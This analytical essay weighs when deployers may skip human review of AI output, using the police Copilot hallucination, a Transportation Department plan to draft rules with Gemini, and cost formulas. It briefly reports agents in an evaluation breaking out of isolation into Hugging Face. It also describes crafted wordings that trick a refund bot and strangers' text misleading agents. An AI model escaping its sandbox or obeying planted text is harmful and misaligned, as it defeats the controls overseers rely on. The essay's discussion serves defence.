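A signature on a decision doesn't prove that the signer considered the case. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI recommend rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would review and sign each decision, but the aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. A referee may be able to find a wrong date in that time, but can hardly consider a claimant's account of how she lost her job.

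Some people prefer a machine because no person is paying attention to them. Someone asking an online pharmacy about incontinence pads may not want a clerk to read the question. Huq cites a 2018 report that users found Woebot, a therapy chatbot, "easier to talk to" because they "don't feel judged". The report is weak evidence about today's systems, but the preference is easy to understand. This reason for preferring a machine holds only if the conversation is private, so a company that lets staff read the chats should tell users.

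*A Right to a Better Decision*, by the law professor Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, argues that many people already prefer services without a human. He cites eBay's automated tool for settling disputes, whose users are more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. Frequent buyers are more likely both to have disputes and to return, so this doesn't prove that users liked the tool. But the evidence is enough to make a universal duty to provide human contact look misguided. Noema's *The Right To Be Free From Automation* defends the opposite preference, and a shop can respect both by letting customers choose.

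### Good enough to replace someone better

The third objection comes from the people who used to do the work. A translator may produce a better brochure than a model, but her client may decide that the model's version is good enough. She then loses the job and readers get duller prose, even if the model's translation is accurate.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it is just good enough to replace workers but hardly more productive than they were. In their account, automation lowers the demand for workers by taking over their tasks, but it also raises demand by making production cheaper, which lets customers buy more or spend their savings elsewhere. So-so automation takes over the tasks but lowers costs too little to create much new work.

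Removing the reviewer makes the deployer's saving much larger, but the technology can still be "so-so", with only a small gain for everyone together. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a brochure and an unreviewed model costs $1. The client saves $99. But if the clumsier text costs readers $95 in wasted time and wrong purchases, the overall gain is only $4. The client may still switch, because it bears little of the readers' loss.

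The objection that models take work from people is weaker when nobody would have paid for the work. Human translators were never going to translate every eBay title, so a model that does it takes little work from them. The objection applies more strongly to a marketplace that used to pay for translated product manuals and now generates them with a model.

Translation also provides some evidence of lost work. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes found in 2025 that translators' employment grew more slowly in parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more. Slower growth doesn't mean mass dismissals, and the study doesn't show how much of the machine output anyone reviewed. But it suggests that free, imperfect translation can replace paid work as well as add to it.

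Evidence about the wider job market is harder to interpret. In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported no widespread displacement, but found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is a gap between groups, so it doesn't mean 19% of young workers lost their jobs to a model.

Lambert and Schindler explain the gap by remote work instead. Many jobs exposed to AI are computer jobs that people can often do from home, and employers may be reluctant to hire beginners they must train remotely. Comparing remote jobs with similarly exposed on-site jobs could help separate the explanations. If the gap were equal in both, remote work would be a poor explanation.

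Neither explanation shows whether models do worse work than the people they replace. Companies sometimes misjudge this themselves, as Klarna and Commonwealth Bank did before finding that they still needed people. Kaebnick mentions the philosopher Shannon Vallor's longer-term worry that people will lose skills once they stop filling the roles that require them. He replies that this isn't obviously bad if AI is really good at the role. That reply is weaker when the AI's work is only good enough, because customers who later want something better may find fewer people able to provide it.

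### Disclosure, a human channel and compensation

Deployers can offer three remedies, each of which works for some of these objections and not for others:

| Objection | Disclosure | Choice of a human channel | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient thought a person wrote the message | Meets it, if she sees the notice before relying on the message | Helps only if she also knows that the other channel is a machine | Usually beside the point |
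| The message or decision deserved a person's attention | Doesn't meet it | Largely meets it, if the person has time and authority | Rarely meets it |
| The output replaced someone whose work was better | Doesn't meet it, but lets customers pay for human work | Keeps some of the jobs | Replaces lost income but not the work itself |

A disclosure has to be easy to notice as well as true. Vanderbilt put its notice in small print at the bottom, where some readers would find it only after taking the email as a personal message and others would miss it. Even a notice at the top wouldn't have satisfied students who thought a university should write its own condolences.

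Customers have a real choice between the bot and a person only if reaching a person is easy. If the bot answers immediately and a person answers after 40 minutes on hold, using the bot doesn't show that customers prefer it. The shop also shouldn't rely on customers to ask for a person. Huq's point about appeals applies here, since confident and well-educated customers may be the first to ask. For injury complaints, it would be fairer to send every customer to a person automatically.

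Compensation is the most direct remedy for displaced workers, but the deployer seldom owes it. An employee may get severance pay, while a freelance translator stops receiving orders. A client that saves $99 on each brochure could pay for the translator's retraining, but it has little reason to unless a contract or a law requires it. Even full compensation wouldn't satisfy Kaebnick's friend, who wanted to write the biography himself.

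## How tolerable errors become serious ones

A decision to skip review may stop being sound even if the deployer counts everyone's losses, tells customers about the bot and gives them an easy way to reach a person. The decision assumed a certain purpose and certain kinds of input. Reusing an output or giving the model a more serious task raises *L*, the average harm per error. Reviewers who stop looking lower the catch rate, *d*, and people who choose inputs to fool the model raise the error rate, *p*. Often nobody redoes the calculation, because no single change looks big enough to require it.

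### A search result becomes evidence

Suppose an employee asks a model for a list of a football club's recent matches as background. If one match is wrong, she loses a minute or two. But she then pastes the list into a briefing, her manager copies it into a report, and a committee uses the report to make an important decision. At each step, the text looks more official and its readers know less about where it came from. The employee had no reason to check the list when she only wanted background, and later readers assume that someone has already checked it.

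Something like this happened at West Midlands Police in England. Aston Villa was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October the city's Safety Advisory Group decided, on police advice, that Maccabi's fans should not attend. After public criticism the group arranged to reconsider on 24 October, and its chair asked the police for a written report. In it, the police stated that Maccabi's last match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs had played no such match. In a letter titled *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary quotes an interviewee who called the claim "an AI hallucination" from a search with Microsoft's Copilot (Cooke, 2026).

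The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared in the report a week later. Other AI output may have contributed. The Home Affairs Committee's parliamentary report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that a police letter of 10 October contained questionable claims about disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before, some of them from an AI search. For instance, the letter said that people had been thrown into the river. Dutch police said the person who ended up in a canal was a Maccabi supporter, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

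People also made many mistakes without Copilot. The later report put the Dutch deployment at 5,000 officers, but Dutch commanders told inspectors they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies, including the invented match, and blamed confirmation bias, since the police had exaggerated the evidence against Maccabi's fans. The force might well have recommended the ban without AI.

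A quick check of West Ham's results would have exposed the invented match, but some of the report's material had not gone through the force's intelligence staff, who should have validated it. When members of Parliament asked where the match had come from, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, first blamed "social media scraping" and later a Google search, and told them that the force did not use AI. He corrected his account in January 2026. Evidence seen by the Home Affairs Committee suggests that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had initially told him about it.

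Guildford retired after the home secretary said she had lost confidence in him. In August the IOPC, the police watchdog, announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet determined whether any of them has a case to answer.

The record of the incident contains a small example of the same problem. The OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, has a summary labelled as AI-generated. The summary describes the police using Copilot to draft the report, but both official inquiries describe them using it for a search. The mistake hardly matters to someone browsing the database, but it could matter if a lawyer or journalist relied on the summary.

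The cost formula can include reuse. Suppose a model gets 4% of background notes wrong, a wrong note costs its reader $2, and a $5 check catches 70% of errors. Each check prevents about six cents of harm, so checking isn't worth $5. If one note in 100 ends up supporting a decision where an error costs $100,000, the average harm per wrong note rises to about $1,000, and each check prevents about $28 of harm. Checking every note is worthwhile if more than about one in 570 is reused this way.

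Checking notes only when somebody reuses them costs much less than checking them all. If ten of 1,000 notes are reused and each check costs $5, the total is $50 instead of $5,000. But the person reusing a note has to know that a model wrote it and that nobody has verified it. A label that stays with the text would help, as would a rule that anyone who puts a fact in a report must first open its source.

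### "Good enough" for federal regulations

People can also apply the standard to a task it doesn't fit. American federal agencies have used AI for years to translate documents and sort public comments. When such uses go well, officials may conclude that a model can produce other kinds of government text, and judge that text by the same standard.

In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's rules include those that keep aircraft in the air and prevent gas pipelines from exploding. According to meeting notes, its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said it didn't need a perfect rule, or even "a very good rule". "We want good enough," he said, adding, "We're flooding the zone." He thought Gemini should produce a draft in no more than 20 minutes, and wanted the department to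 get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

The plan was for drafting, so people would still review the rules before they took effect. At a demonstration in December, a presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing and staff could do the rest. One employee took this to mean that the staff's job would be to proofread. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs would then review the draft. The Administrative Procedure Act also generally requires an agency to let the public comment on a proposed rule before issuing a final one, which people can challenge in court.

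Some staff still objected that writing rules takes knowledge of the subject and of existing law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared it to having a high school intern write the rules. When the presenter asked Gemini for a sample proposal, the result seemed to lack the text of the regulation. According to a staff member, the department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished at the time.

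One attendee recalled the presenter saying that most of a rule's preamble was just "word salad", but mistakes in it can be serious because an agency uses the preamble to explain its decision. Courts can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, points out that judges often examine these explanations closely for errors of fact or logic. A false statement in the preamble could therefore lead a court to strike down a sensible rule.

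Ascher, who works for the policy organisation Governing for Impact, published *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) on a Harvard Law School website. The essay recommends treating a model like a junior employee whose work needs checking, with more review where a mistake would do more harm. It also advises agencies not to use a model where checking its answer takes as much work as doing the task. For example, a lawyer can check whether a rule is consistent with one court case, but would struggle to verify a model's claim that the rule is consistent with every relevant precedent.

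The essay also argues that the amount of text an agency generates should depend on how much its staff can review. Suppose a rule and its preamble run to 300 pages, and a careful lawyer needs ten minutes a page, or 50 hours. Ten lawyers with 120 hours each per month can review 24 such documents. If Gemini lets the department produce 100 a month, the lawyers would still nominally review each one, but they would have only 12 hours for it, or less than two and a half minutes a page. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return to office, including more than 100 lawyers.

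The best argument for the plan is that delay also does harm. Complex rules can take years, and a safety rule that arrives two years late leaves people unprotected in the meantime. If models can shorten the routine parts, staff might have more time for the difficult ones. The essay accepts that models could help with much of an agency's work, but it is extremely sceptical of automating most of it. Zerzan's remarks suggest that he wanted to use the saved time to write more rules rather than better ones.

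A "good enough" standard makes sense for product blurbs because a shop writes thousands of them and none matters much. But a single bad safety rule can affect everyone who lives near a pipeline, and a hundred decent rules on other subjects don't make up for it.

The procedures have since become more demanding. A Department of Transportation rule that took effect in May requires each rulemaking to include a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned explanation of why it doesn't need one, according to National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). For each significant new regulation, the department must also identify at least ten existing burdens to revoke, which gives it a reason to want more drafts. By July, concern was growing that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend, according to Newhouse's *AI's growing role in rulemaking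 raises new transparency questions* (2026).

### When nothing goes wrong for a long time

A deployer's checks can weaken even if the model stays on the same task. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle accident of January 1986. The shuttle broke apart after launch, killing all seven people aboard, because rubber seals in its booster rockets failed in unusually cold weather. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any. Each time, they analysed the damage and decided the risk was acceptable, and the flights continued. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, they came to see the damage as normal rather than as a warning.

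Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that people at NASA had mostly followed the rules and believed they were acting safely. They also kept inspecting the seals, so the problem was a change in what they accepted. A clerk reviewing a model's messages can likewise come to treat small inaccuracies as normal, but she can also stop reading carefully.

Experience may teach her that this is safe. Suppose she skips 20 checks a day, 250 days a year, and one skipped check in 10,000 leads to a serious loss. The chance of getting through the year without one is

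$$0.9999^{5{,}000} \approx 0.61$$

Most clerks who do this will therefore have a clean year, and their colleagues may copy them.

When reviewers catch fewer errors, the model can also appear more accurate. If 3% of refund messages contain errors and a clerk catches 70% of them, she finds 21 errors in every 1,000 messages. If her catch rate falls to 20%, she finds six. A manager who still assumes that she catches 70% will estimate the error rate at 0.86%. Refund messages are worth checking only if more than about 1.14% are wrong, so the manager cancels the review, even though the error rate is still 3%. It would be better to restore the clerk's catch rate.

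To find out whether the clerk is catching a smaller share of errors than before, the shop can put some deliberately wrong messages in her queue and count how many she notices. It must remove the ones she misses before they reach customers.

There is less direct evidence of how quickly people stop reviewing language models' output. Experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often, but they also interrupted the agent more, and people who distrusted it may have stopped using it, so the higher rate may not reflect declining attention. Automation bias makes such a decline plausible, but deployers should measure it among their own staff.

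### Inputs chosen to cause errors

An error rate also depends on who is sending the inputs. If *P*(*x*) is the share of messages with wording *x*, and *e*(*x*) is the chance that the model gets that wording wrong, the error rate is

$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,e(x)$$

A wording that reliably fools the bot adds almost nothing to *p*, because ordinary customers rarely use it. But someone who wants an undeserved refund can search for such a wording and use it every time. The error rate on his messages may be close to 100%, even though the bot has not changed.

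Suppose the shop gets 100,000 requests a month, and one ordinary request in a million contains, by chance, a wording that makes the bot grant any refund. This will happen about once every ten months, and an audit of 300 random requests has a 0.03% chance of including such a request. If somebody discovers the wording and shares it online, thousands of people could use it the next day. They will also choose the most expensive refunds they can get, so the average loss per error will rise along with the error rate.

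When Liang and colleagues enriched the vocabulary of essays that detectors had flagged, most of those essays got past the detectors. A detector's accuracy on unaltered essays is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work once students know how it works.

People other than customers may also choose the input. An agent may read emails, web pages and documents written by strangers, some of whom would benefit from misleading it. A judgement that errors were tolerable when the agent read only the shop's own files doesn't apply once it also reads text from strangers.

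Testing by people trying to cause errors can find some weaknesses, but it can't show that none remain. The shop should also limit the damage in advance. A daily cap on refunds, for example, applies whatever an attacker writes. Such limits need testing too, because they can fail. The research organisation METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July.

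### Whether better management can prevent this

Defenders of unreviewed use can reply that these are all failures of management, and that the original decision was sound and the organisation should have kept to it. Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* similarly argues that the police case shouldn't lead public bodies to pause their adoption of new technology. A deployer could allow unreviewed output for a fixed purpose and for one year, and renew the permission only after a fresh audit. Checking 300 replies at two minutes each would take only ten hours.

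Limiting Copilot to a fixed purpose would have helped the police only if staff had followed the limit. Its use was apparently unauthorised, and the chief constable told members of Parliament that his force did not use AI. Managers can't enforce limits on a tool they don't know their staff are using. A rule requiring someone to verify every factual claim in a report, whatever its source, would have been more useful. The force already had staff who could do this, but some of the material never reached them.

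The people who received the report could also have questioned it. The Home Affairs Committee found that the Safety Advisory Group had not challenged the police enough, although the events in Amsterdam were publicly documented. An organisation that relies on other people's documents needs its own checks, because it can't tell how well the sender managed its models.

Such checks will probably become more important as British police use more AI. *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (Police Professional, 2026) reports on a study that counted 70 AI tools in use, on trial or in development across criminal justice in England and Wales, and found that accountability was falling further behind. The article also describes a kidnapping case in which AI reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours, which led to an early guilty plea. When a tool saves that much time, managers have good reason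 to find more uses for it and may be reluctant to let its permission expire.

At the Transportation Department, the general counsel himself proposed the lower standard, so an internal rule that he could change would have offered little protection. Public comment and the courts are better safeguards because he doesn't control them. But they come late in the process, and a court can review a rule only if somebody brings a case.

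Putting an expiry date on each approval would help stop checks from weakening over time, but only if renewal starts from the original standard. NASA held formal reviews before shuttle launches, but reviewers accepted the damaged seals partly because earlier reviewers had accepted them. If a shop first approved its bot on condition that fewer than 1% of refund messages were wrong, it should apply the same limit the next year, even if customers haven't complained about an error rate of 3%.

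New audits can detect a model that has become less accurate or a clerk who has stopped reading. They are much less effective against hostile input, because last month's random sample contains only the tricks people were already using. A shop can't predict when an attack will come, so it needs a cap on refunds and someone who can switch the bot off as soon as payments rise.
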